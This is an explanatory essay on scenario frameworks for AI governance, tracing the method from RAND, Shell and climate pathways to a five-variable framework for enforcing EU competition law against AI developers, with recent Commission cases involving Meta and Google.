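# Scenario frameworks for governing AI: how the variables are chosen and used

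## What scenario-based anticipatory governance is

Scenario-based anticipatory governance is a way of making policy for a technology whose development nobody can predict. Analysts describe several possible futures for the technology, work out how a law or institution would perform in each, and change the law or institution where it would fail. The British government, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries) and several think tanks have recently applied the method to artificial intelligence. The method combines scenarios, which come from military and corporate planning, with anticipatory governance, which grew out of research on how to regulate new technologies, particularly nanotechnology.

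### The Collingridge dilemma

Scenario-based anticipatory governance responds to a timing problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can steer it fairly easily but seldom knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

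A technology becomes harder to control mainly because people arrange their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct controls that experience has by then shown to be desirable. Platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, made possible by cheap satellite positioning and mobile devices, are a fairly recent example. According to the OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, it took years to understand how they affected housing markets, tax revenue and social security. By then many drivers and landlords depended on the platforms for income.

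Genus and Stirling's main complaint is that people cite the dilemma much more often than Collingridge's answers to it. Collingridge, who did not think control was hopeless, suggested keeping several technical options open so that a society never depends on just one. He also suggested preferring technologies that people can correct after a mistake. For example, a system of many small production units is easier to change than one of a few huge, specialised plants. Neither answer requires predicting the technology's effects. Scenario work similarly tries to make policy less dependent on a correct prediction.

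### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology's possible futures before anyone knows its effects. The usual academic definition comes from Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which describes it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". The last clause addresses Collingridge's problem. Guston divides the capacity into foresight, public engagement, and integration, in which social scientists and natural scientists work together during the research. He draws on the early years of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative and answers critics who doubted that the public could usefully discuss a technology it had barely heard of.

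Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, came to the idea from inside government. Fuerth, in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), describes a White House given to "furious improvisation", where each crisis pushes longer-term questions aside. Fuerth's remedy has four components:

- a system for producing foresight;
- a network that carries the foresight into policy decisions;
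- feedback on how policies perform once they are in force;
- an institutional culture that is open to unwelcome ideas.

The second component is easy to underestimate. The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the government on long-range questions, had published studies of the future for years, sometimes drawing on hundreds of scholars, but Fuerth saw little sign that these had affected officials' thinking. In *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, Fuerth and Faber (2012) therefore made eighteen specific proposals for organising foresight and thirty-eight for getting government agencies to act together.

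The OECD turned these ideas into official guidance in its 2024 *Framework for anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies them to AI. Scenarios belong to strategic intelligence, along with tools such as a running database of AI incidents, so they are a fairly small part of anticipatory governance.

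In ordinary regulation, a regulator usually acts on a harm that has occurred or is already measurable, and the resulting rule stays in force until the legislature changes it. Anticipatory governance also examines effects that have not appeared yet, and it plans for revision from the start. For instance, a legislature might include a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless renewed, or a regulator might run a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test products under relaxed rules.

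Careful drafting has limits, though. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in AI policy in two rounds during 2024. They broadly agreed that the durability of European AI law would depend more on its implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

### Variables, values and scenarios

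A *variable* is a feature of the future that could turn out in different ways, such as the speed at which AI improves. Other writers call it a parameter, a dimension, an axis or a critical uncertainty. A variable's *values* are the states it can take, such as slow and fast. Choosing one value for every variable gives the outline of a *scenario*, a coherent description of one possible future, not a prediction. A *scenario framework* is the set of variables, their values and the rules for combining them.

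The smallest useful framework has two variables with two values each. For example, the variables could be the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the number of frontier developers (few or many). A frontier developer is a company or state that builds AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Suppose a government wants to license every new frontier system before release and expects each review to take nine months.

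| | Few frontier developers | Many frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | A handful of companies bring out a new system every two years or so. The regulator finishes its reviews in good time. | Dozens of developers in many countries release systems. The regulator lacks reviewers, and some developers are beyond its reach. |
| **Fast progress** | A handful of companies replace their systems every few months. Each review ends after the system under review is out of date. | Reviews come too late, and the regulator covers only some of the developers. |

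The table shows two separate weaknesses in the licensing plan, but not which future is coming. Shorter reviews would help if progress is fast. They would do nothing about developers abroad, so the government would also need agreements with other countries to cover those developers.

This two-by-two layout is the standard one for beginners. The Government Office for Science teaches it to British civil servants in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) and warns them to keep the two variables independent. If fast progress always drove out everyone except the richest companies, for example, the bottom right-hand scenario could not occur and the framework would contain only three futures. The layout also leaves out a great deal. The table above doesn't cover whether the systems behave as their developers intend, so a government worried about that would need a third variable.

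### Forecasts, wargames and plans

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. "AI will probably do most office work by 2035" is a forecast, and so is "There is a 20% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035". The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, similarly distinguishes forecasts, which indicate the outcomes that someone considers most likely, from scenarios, which are "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods".

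One reason to leave likelihoods out of scenarios is that many forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. Another is that people often misread a range of outcomes. The OECD observes that they tend to treat the middle of the range as the real future or dismiss the improbable end. Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking very narrow questions, such as whether a given country will have a violent coup within two years, but the answers are then less useful for general policy.

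Leaving out probabilities creates two problems. Anyone can check a forecast against events and score the forecaster, but a scenario can't be judged wrong just because it never happened. A government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario, which is hard to do without some view, even an unspoken one, of how likely each is.

The case for scenarios is strongest under *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of outcomes. An insurer who prices fire cover does not face it, because records of past fires give usable odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute, defines the condition by disagreement or ignorance about any of these:

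- how the main forces in a system affect one another;
- what probabilities to put on the important variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The last item involves more than prediction, because two officials could expect the same effect of AI on employment and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for use across the British government, goes further and states that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. That seems too strong for AI. We will know by 2030 whether progress has slowed, but officials have to write the rules before then.

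Unlike a wargame, a scenario has no players and no moves, though people also confuse the two. In a wargame, as NATO defines it, players make decisions, the rules create friction, and feedback shows the players the consequences. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) notes that players often discover a need for decisions they had not anticipated. A scenario can still serve as the starting position for a game. In one exercise in the *Toolkit*, participants play a company or a charity and choose a response to an existing scenario.

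A plan also differs from a scenario, because it sets out what its owner intends to do. Choosing a preferred future and planning backwards from it to the present is called *backcasting*. A scenario may describe a future that everybody would like to avoid, and in policy work it usually leaves out the government's own actions. *AI Scenarios 2030* assumes no intervention by the British government in any of its five futures, because officials could not use a scenario to test the government's response if the scenario already contained it.

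### Why AI invites the method

Experts disagree about where AI is heading even over short periods. *AI Scenarios 2030* looks only four years ahead, yet its scenarios range from AI outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI outperforming experts at virtually all of them. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios for the same year, and Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five more in *Advanced AI*, including a plateau in capabilities. Ojanen and colleagues also found disagreement in the first round of their small survey. Most of the 22 respondents expected AI to bring significant change and significant risk within twenty years, but only 36% thought the effects would be transformative and 18% thought the risks would be extreme.

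AI can change a great deal in less time than it takes to pass a law. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation group METR on the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete with a success rate of about 50%. Between March 2024 and February 2026, that length rose from roughly 4 minutes to 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. These figures cover only software work.

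Faster lawmaking would not be enough. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worries that the AI Act may also have come too early, because it could commit institutions to a course that does not fit how AI develops and will be difficult to amend. Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma can thus apply to the same law. Political conditions change as well as technology. In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of its digital legislation, which Ojanen and colleagues attribute to geopolitical competition. A framework with only technical variables would not have accounted for this.

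### The steps in building and using a framework

Methods differ in detail, but most of them go through roughly the following steps.

1. Analysts settle the question: which policy they want to examine, for whom, and how far ahead they will look. The *Toolkit* recommends at least five years and usually ten to twenty. Frameworks for AI often look less far ahead, as the 2030 scenarios do.
2. They choose the variables. A good candidate is important to the policy and also uncertain. Something important that everyone expects to turn out the same way belongs in every scenario as a fixed assumption.
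3. They give each variable its values, often two extremes that are still plausible, sometimes with a middle value between them.
4. They combine the values. Five variables with two values each already give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, too many for officials to work with, so analysts discard those that contradict themselves (morphological analysis is the systematic way to do this) and keep a handful that differ usefully.
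5. They write each surviving combination up as a description of a world, in enough detail for a reader to reason about it.
6. They run a *stress test*, which means checking how the policy would perform in each scenario of the set. A policy that works in all of them is a candidate for adoption now. One that works only in some needs changes, or can wait in reserve as a contingency plan.
7. They pick *signposts*, observable events or measurements that show which scenario the world is moving towards. For the licensing plan above, a regulator could track the number of months between major releases, and shorten its reviews when that number approaches nine.

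## How scenarios were used in earlier policy work

Military analysts, an oil company and climate scientists worked out most of these steps long before anyone applied them to AI, though each group chose its variables quite differently.

### Nuclear war at RAND

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, used scenarios in the 1950s to study war between two nuclear powers. No such war had been fought, so there were no records for calculating the odds. Many people also thought such a war would be the end of everything, so they had no reason to prefer one preparation to another.

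Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) analyzed nuclear war through scenarios whose variables included how the war started, what each side attacked, how much warning people received and what shelters they had. Kahn compared the results by the number of American dead and the years the economy would need to recover. One table runs from 2 million dead and one year of recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years.

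A government could influence several of these variables. If shelters could move the country to a better row of the table, that was a reason to pay for them. Critics replied that such calm comparisons made nuclear war look manageable and therefore made it more likely. The recovery times were also largely guesswork, because they assumed that the survivors would still have a society able to rebuild. The Kennedy administration began marking and stocking public fallout shelters in 1961, but Congress would not pay for a much larger programme. It is hard to tell how much Kahn's scenarios influenced either decision.

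Kahn treated a scenario more as a sequence of events than as a combination of variables' values. *On Escalation* (1965), which predates the scenario grids that are now common, sets out 44 steps from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war so that readers can consider where governments might stop.

### Oil supply at Shell

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adapted Kahn's approach to business. Shell's first experimental scenarios, in 1971, varied obvious quantities such as economic growth and the share of oil revenue that producing countries would demand. Managers found the scenarios of little use because they already knew that prices could be high or low, and the scenarios gave them no reason to act on either possibility.

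Wack's team then looked at why producing countries would want to sell oil. The two variables that mattered most were how much oil a country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not spend much more money at home, so it had little reason to pump faster. Iran could spend everything it earned, but its reserves were more limited. No large producer had both the oil and the motive to keep up with rising demand at low prices. Wack concluded that a price rise was close to certain and that only its timing and form were uncertain.

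The 1972 scenarios had a new purpose, to show managers how much they were assuming when they expected business to continue as usual. One scenario described a future in which the oil market carried on as before, and spelled out the unlikely events that this would require.

After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut oil supplies, and by January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Advocates of scenario planning often credit the method with saving Shell from paralysis during the crisis, according to Brundage's doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The story has made scenario planning famous, but it concerns one company and comes largely from that company's own planners. Wack also conceded in his 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles that much of the company had not acted on the scenarios before the crisis.

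### Security planning in Norway

During the Cold War, Norway could plan its defence around one main threat, a Soviet invasion in the north. Afterwards, no single threat was serious enough to determine what forces the country needed. Analysts at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment therefore turned to morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky had developed in the 1940s to search for possible inventions and explanations.

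Iver Johansen describes the Norwegian work in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018). The variables are who carries out a hostile act, what they want, how they go about it and what means they use. Analysts list the possible values of each variable and discard combinations that make no sense, such as a criminal gang invading with armoured divisions. They group the rest into a few classes, including strategic attack, coercion by military threat and terrorism. Planners then write a detailed scenario for each class and estimate how a proposed set of forces would cope with it.

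Morphological analysis makes it harder to overlook a threat just because nobody finds it vivid. It doesn't protect against a missing variable, though, because analysts can only combine the variables they have listed. The Centre for Future Generations later used the method for its AI scenarios, together with expert groups modelled on the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's views between rounds. The think tank describes how it combined these tools with judgement, but doesn't claim that others could repeat the process exactly.

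### Climate pathways built around the policy problem

Climate researchers have built the most elaborate scenario framework in any area of policy. An earlier set of scenarios, which the IPCC published in 2000, had two main axes: whether societies gave priority to economic growth or to the environment, and whether the world became more integrated or more regional. These are causes of emissions, but very different causes can lead to similar emissions, so scenarios far apart on the axes could present a government with much the same problem.

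Brian O'Neill and colleagues proposed the *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (SSPs) in 2014. They first chose two outcomes as the axes, the difficulty of cutting emissions and the difficulty of adapting to a changed climate. They then worked backwards to the population growth, incomes, education, technology and institutions that could produce those outcomes.

| | Adapting is easier | Adapting is harder |
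|---|---|---|
| **Cutting emissions is harder** | SSP5, fossil-fuelled development. Fast growth makes people rich enough to protect themselves, but the economy depends on coal, oil and gas. | SSP3, regional rivalry. Countries turn inwards, poor regions grow slowly and clean technology spreads slowly. |
| **Cutting emissions is easier** | SSP1, sustainability. Education and health improve and people use less energy. | SSP4, inequality. A rich minority has good low-carbon technology, while many people remain poor and exposed. |

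A fifth pathway, SSP2, lies in the middle and assumes that current social and economic trends broadly continue.

The choice of axes guarantees that the set contains different policy problems. But nobody can observe "difficulty of adapting" directly, so an official who wants signposts has to track the causes, such as school enrolment or the price of solar panels. The difficulty also varies greatly between countries in the same scenario.

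The SSPs describe societies, but climate models need quantities of greenhouse gases and changes in land use, so researchers developed separate emissions pathways. The four published in 2011, the *Representative Concentration Pathways* (RCPs), are numbered by how much extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100. In RCP8.5, that is 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A scenario such as SSP5-8.5 combines the society described in SSP5 with that amount of extra energy.

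Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* why emissions are kept separate from descriptions of society. Many different societies could produce similar emissions, and a climate model gives much the same result whichever society produced them. Climate models also take so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. Other researchers can reuse those results with as many descriptions of society as they like.

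Suppose a coastal city wants to know whether its sea defences will be adequate. It can combine one projection of sea-level rise with SSP5, in which the city can afford higher walls, and then with SSP3, in which it probably can't. The sea-level rise is the same in both cases, so any difference in damage comes from differences between the two societies. Some combinations don't work, however. When modellers tried them, only SSP5 reached the emissions of the highest pathway without climate policy, and no model could make SSP3 meet the strictest climate targets.

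The original SSPs also deliberately leave out new climate policy so that researchers can add a policy and measure its effect. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out intervention by the British government for the same reason. The emissions scenarios leave out the damage climate change would do, because researchers who study that damage would otherwise count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this omission matters most in the high-emissions scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. A world that warms severely might not keep growing and emitting as the scenario assumes. AI scenarios without government action face a similar difficulty, since a future with many serious accidents would probably provoke some response.

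### The dispute over RCP8.5

The RCP8.5 emissions pathway was near the top of the range in published studies, with coal use growing roughly fivefold by 2100. It was also the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, so researchers who needed a scenario without such policy used it. Many of them called it "business as usual", which readers could easily take to mean the expected future.

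Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned the coal assumptions in 2017. In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the pathway as the likely result of doing nothing. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, on the grounds that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%. This match is fairly weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways hardly differ in their first fifteen years. A better defence is that a very high scenario helps scientists study how the climate responds to strong warming. This justifies running the scenario in a model but not calling it business as usual.

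Van Vuuren and colleagues exclude emissions this high from the seven scenarios that climate models began running in 2026. They judge such emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the old scenarios assumed. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) uses one simple climate model to compare the new "High" scenario with SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

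| | SSP5-8.5 | New High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 | about 126 billion tonnes | 55 billion tonnes |
| Total emitted, 2024–2100 | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes |
| Central estimate of warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Underlying society | SSP5 | SSP3 |

The last row shows how modellers used the original axes to choose between scenarios. SSP3 and SSP5 gave similar emissions, so the modellers chose SSP3, in which society would find it harder to adapt, because they could learn more from it about severe risks.

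The new set also drops scenarios that have no climate policy. "High" assumes that governments roll back existing measures, while "Medium" keeps policy as it stood in 2025. The scenarios at the low end are slightly higher than before, because some overshoot of the 1.5°C target now seems unavoidable. The names are also plainer and describe only the course of emissions.

Climate policy and cheap solar panels explain only part of the fall at the top of the range. The central warming estimate for SSP5-8.5 is roughly 1.7°C above the one for current policies. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and the rest to a starting point that was never very likely. Even under the lower scenario, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than the central estimate, according to the modellers' own summary, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. Emissions and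 the climate's response to them are separate uncertainties, but RCP8.5 encouraged people to treat them as one.

The mislabelling had political consequences. In May 2025, an executive order by US President Donald Trump listed the previous administration's use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later, Trump announced that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) points out that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not develop or own the scenarios.

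Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, thinks the mistake could happen again. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he blames the original misuse on researchers who failed to correct early errors. He also claims that a newspaper article Hausfather co-wrote brought RCP8.5 back through the new scenarios, and objects that it called them "forecasts". Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, a choice that other researchers dispute. They also warn against treating Medium as the most likely scenario, but I don't expect the warning to be enough, because people who need a single reference case will probably choose Medium anyway.

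The process is also too slow for AI frameworks that look only to 2030. The previous generation of scenarios used historical data only up to 2015, so several of its "future" years had already passed when the IPCC reported on the results in 2021. Work on the new set began with a meeting in June 2023, and the first model runs followed about three years later.

### The first uses in AI governance

Miles Brundage's dissertation brought scenario planning into AI governance from research on anticipatory governance, which his committee chair, David Guston, studied. Brundage tried three methods. In expert elicitation, specialists gave structured judgements about malicious uses of AI. His formal modelling included using game theory to examine what kind of contest an "AI arms race" would be. He used scenario planning to find features of the future that experts had not yet thought through.

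The scenario workshop took place in Oxford in June 2017 with eleven participants, most of them experts. They looked for variables that were uncertain, important and open to influence, and chose two: whether AI development was competitive or cooperative, and whether governments treated it mainly as a security matter. People had often treated these as the same question, as if security concerns always led to rivalry. The grid formed by the two variables included a world in which governments worry a great deal about AI and respond with joint arms control.

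Choosing the variables took so long that the group never turned its notes into full narratives. Brundage had expected participants to become less confident in their predictions, but their average confidence hardly changed, going from 58.75 to 58.59 out of 100. A group of eleven was too small for a conclusive result either way. Some participants, however, said they had begun to consider a wider range of futures.

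Brundage also ran a rudimentary stress test. He searched two influential AI policy documents, a 2016 White House report and a 2017 paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, for the security problems the workshop had raised. Neither contained the word "terrorist", and both mentioned crime only in connection with criminal justice and war crimes. The search pointed to a gap in the documents, though a word search can't show how a policy would perform.

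In a 2019 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher and David Paradice proposed *scenario mapping*, which focuses more on the routes to advanced AI than on a few contrasting end states. Experts draw possible developments as points in a network and connect each to the developments it could lead to. Unlike a two-by-two grid, the map can show that several routes pass through the same breakthrough, which would make that breakthrough a useful signpost. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts what research on AI forecasting should come first. Fifteen of the 32 people they invited took part, and one of the resulting priorities was how to make forecasts useful for decisions.

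*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a review that dates from the late 2010s, compares a broader range of methods, from novels and films to surveys and role-play. Fiction is imaginative but has to entertain, which favours robots and extreme outcomes. Surveys record what experts believe but not why. Workshops can combine several kinds of expertise, but they are expensive and their results depend heavily on who attends. Avin thought the largest gap was the lack of realistic role-play informed by data, and the review led directly to the game *Intelligence Rising*.

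Brundage's main complaint about earlier AI scenarios was that their authors seldom explained where the variables came from or which decision the scenarios should inform. His own workshop only partly fixed the second problem, because its stated purpose was to guide future research. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield chose a much more specific target in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a short article on the legal site Verfassungsblog. Their variables are mostly features of AI development, such as its speed and the number of developers, so they resemble the causes in the older climate scenarios more than the axes of the SSPs. Hua and Belfield then bring in the policy problem by asking how each variable would affect the enforcement of EU competition law.

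## A five-variable framework applied to EU competition law

Competition law restricts what companies may do to gain or exploit market power. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing. Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, for instance by shutting out rivals. The European Commission enforces both articles and can block mergers. Since 2023 it has also enforced the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties in advance for *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers.

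Hua and Belfield ask whether competition law can still achieve its aims as AI advances, especially towards *transformative AI*, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They chose EU law because it applies to foreign companies that do business in the EU, including the big American technology companies. Their 2022 Verfassungsblog article uses six variables, while the full August 2023 paper, from the AI, ethics and society conference AIES, uses five.

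### Four tests of effective enforceability

Hua and Belfield use the term *effective enforceability* for how well the law achieves its aims in practice. They concentrate on four tests:

1. **Jurisdiction.** The law has to cover the conduct. It may not do so if a state is responsible and can claim immunity.
2. **Loopholes.** Courts have to apply the law as legislators intended. Suppose two companies' pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies. Article 101 prohibits agreements, so it might not apply.
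3. **Detection.** Regulators need the independence, money and expertise to discover an infringement and win the case.
4. **Remedy or sanction.** The outcome has to deal with the harm.

A case can pass three of these tests and still achieve nothing. For example, the Commission might prove beyond doubt that a company drove out its competitors, but only after they had closed.

The table lists the 2023 paper's five variables. Their values come from a review of scenario methods that Katzke wrote for Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group. The predictions come from the Verfassungsblog article and assume that the other variables stay the same. The last column is an inference from the reasons Hua and Belfield give.

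| Variable | Values | Enforcement is stronger when | Tests mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key inputs | Algorithms, compute or data as the bottleneck | Compute is the bottleneck | Detection, remedy |
| Speed | Three, from slow to fast | Development is slow | Loopholes, detection, remedy |
| Capability | Three, from lower to higher | Capability is lower | Detection |
| Number of actors | One; three to five; tens or more | There is one | Detection |
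| Nature and relationship of actors | Six combinations of companies or states, competing or cooperating | The actors are private companies | Jurisdiction |

### Key inputs

Progress in AI depends on better algorithms, more data and more *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs a system. The scarcest of these is the bottleneck. Hua and Belfield argue that if the bottleneck is compute, a regulator can measure how much a company has when assessing its market power. The regulator can also order the company to transfer some compute to a competitor, or to sell a part of its business that owns compute. Data is harder to transfer because of privacy law, and talented staff may leave.

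The argument switches from algorithms to talent without explanation. Nobody can force a researcher to work for a new owner, but a regulator could order a company to license an algorithm. Algorithms might therefore be easier to deal with than the comparison suggests, if the regulator could identify the important ones.

Measuring compute is also only a first step towards proving market power. If a developer rents all its compute from a cloud provider, the provider controls the bottleneck, and the developer's own holdings are weak evidence of its market power. Ojanen and colleagues warn that rules aimed at compute could quickly become obsolete if AI models became much more efficient.

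The Commission has so far made more progress on data than on compute. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the first review of the DMA, lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services, none of which is a cloud service. The law firm Slaughter and May reports three investigations into cloud computing. Two concern whether Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services should become gatekeeper services, and the third concerns whether the DMA's duties suit cloud markets.

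On data, the European Commission decided in July 2026 how Google must share information from its search engine with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the decision's multi-stage method for anonymising the data and its formula for setting the price. Google had owed competitors this access since March 2024, but its offer had been ineffective.

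Privacy caused the trouble that Hua and Belfield expected, but it did not prevent a remedy. The contrast with compute is weaker evidence against them, because the DMA contains an explicit duty to share search data but no similar duty for compute.

### Speed of development

Hua and Belfield argue that faster development is likely to weaken enforcement, because new products may harm competition in ways the existing rules don't fully cover. A regulator may also take so long to bring a case that competitors have already left the market. A fine won't bring them back, and the offender may have earned enough in the meantime to make the conduct worthwhile.

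Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion makes an extra €2 billion a year by excluding its rivals. EU law caps a fine at 10% of yearly turnover, so the company can be fined at most €5 billion. If the Commission decides after one year, the company has gained €2 billion and could be fined more than that. After four years, it has gained €8 billion and would be €3 billion ahead even after the maximum fine.

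Real cases can take longer than that. In 2018 the Commission first fined Google for practices on its Android phone system. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine over those practices in July 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The Commission's AI-related decisions of summer 2026 came more quickly, with one exception.

| Subject | Case opened | Decision | Date or deadline for change |
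|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: rival AI assistants on WhatsApp (competition law) | December 2025 | June 2026 | Five working days |
| Google: Android features for rival AI assistants (DMA) | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Google: sharing search data (DMA) | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| Google: favouring its own services in Search, and restricting app developers (DMA) | March 2024 | July 2026 | 60 days |

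The last case took 28 months, although one purpose of the DMA was to avoid slow competition cases. It ended in fines totalling €890 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google had proposed how to apply the decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Search, but talks were to continue.

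Meta's case is the best test of the speed argument, since it arose under competition law itself. In October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own assistant. In March 2026 it let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued.

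Such an order is an *interim measure*. The Commission can impose one before finishing the case, but it must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, warned in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Hua and Belfield had made the same argument four years earlier.

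Their prediction therefore assumes that the regulator cannot speed up when the technology does. Interim measures lessen this problem, but the Commission seldom uses them. The Meta order was the second interim measures order under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition procedure, and the first since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). It came nearly eight months after the policy it suspended.

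An interim order works best when it can restore an earlier state of affairs. The Commission could tell Meta to return to its terms from before October 2025. If WhatsApp had never admitted other assistants, the Commission would have had to design new terms before deciding the case.

Acting early also increases the risk of mistakes. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order can last until June 2029 and that Meta planned to appeal. Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" that would let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission could still find at the end of the case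 that Meta had broken no rule, after rivals had received up to three years of free access.

A quick decision doesn't necessarily change products quickly. The Commission took less than six months to specify how Google must open Android to rival assistants, for example so that users can start them by voice, but users will only begin to benefit a year later. According to a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, the final version also gave Google back some of the control that the April draft had taken away.

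Fast development could even help competition in some markets. If a better system may appear within months, a leading company has less time to exploit its position. The prediction that fast development harms competition is more convincing where users tend to stay with the first assistant they tried, or where one company controls how they find assistants.

### Capability

*Capability* means the tasks that an AI system, or a collection of systems, can accomplish. Hua and Belfield expect enforcement to work better when capability is lower. A company with transformative AI could use it to disguise how much market power it has, or to hide a cartel through better communications, surveillance or financial structures.

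The effect of wealth is less clear. Very capable AI might make its owner so rich that the public demanded action. If the wealth were less visible, the owner might instead use it to influence regulators until they were unwilling to bring a case. Hua and Belfield describe both possibilities but do not say which is more likely.

The concealment argument depends on companies having much better AI than the authorities. A regulator with a similar system could search millions of internal messages for signs of a cartel, or compare prices across a whole market every day. The capability gap between the two sides therefore matters more than the absolute level. A framework could include that gap as a separate variable, and governments could narrow it by buying access to the best systems.

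The Commission's recent cases do not test this prediction. Meta announced its ban in its terms for business customers, so the Commission did not have to uncover it.

### Number of actors

The number of leading developers can range from one that is clearly ahead, to a group of three to five, to tens or hundreds with similar capabilities. Hua and Belfield think competition law may be easier to enforce against a monopolist than in a market with many developers, because a regulator can more easily prove the monopolist's market power. The monopolist's acquisitions may also face stricter review.

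The prediction concerns how easily a regulator could win a case, not how healthy the market is, so it doesn't conflict with competition law's purpose of preventing monopoly. EU law also doesn't prohibit dominance as such. A developer that became the only one at the frontier by building better systems would have done nothing illegal, and the Commission could act only if the developer abused its position or tried to buy another company.

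Hua and Belfield warn, however, that one developer might accumulate enough wealth and power to weaken enforcement. This is the same capture problem that arises under the capability variable, so the developer may be an easy target only while it is not too powerful.

The Verfassungsblog article makes no separate prediction for three to five actors, although the present market is much closer to a small leading group than to either extreme. This case is legally awkward because there may be no single company dominant enough for Article 102 to apply, and companies that watch one another closely can avoid competing on price without making an agreement that Article 101 would prohibit.

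Small groups can also become more closely connected through partnerships and investments. Linklaters, another law firm, notes that the EU and British authorities reviewed several AI partnerships under their merger rules and cleared them all without conditions. These deals may have been harmless, but the clearances don't show whether the authorities would treat a monopolist more strictly.

### Nature and relationship of actors

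Competition law applies to an *undertaking*, roughly any body that offers goods or services on a market. A private AI company clearly qualifies. A state, or an organisation linked to one, may be able to claim immunity or other defences based on sovereignty. Hua and Belfield therefore expect enforcement to be weaker against states and against private actors that behave like states.

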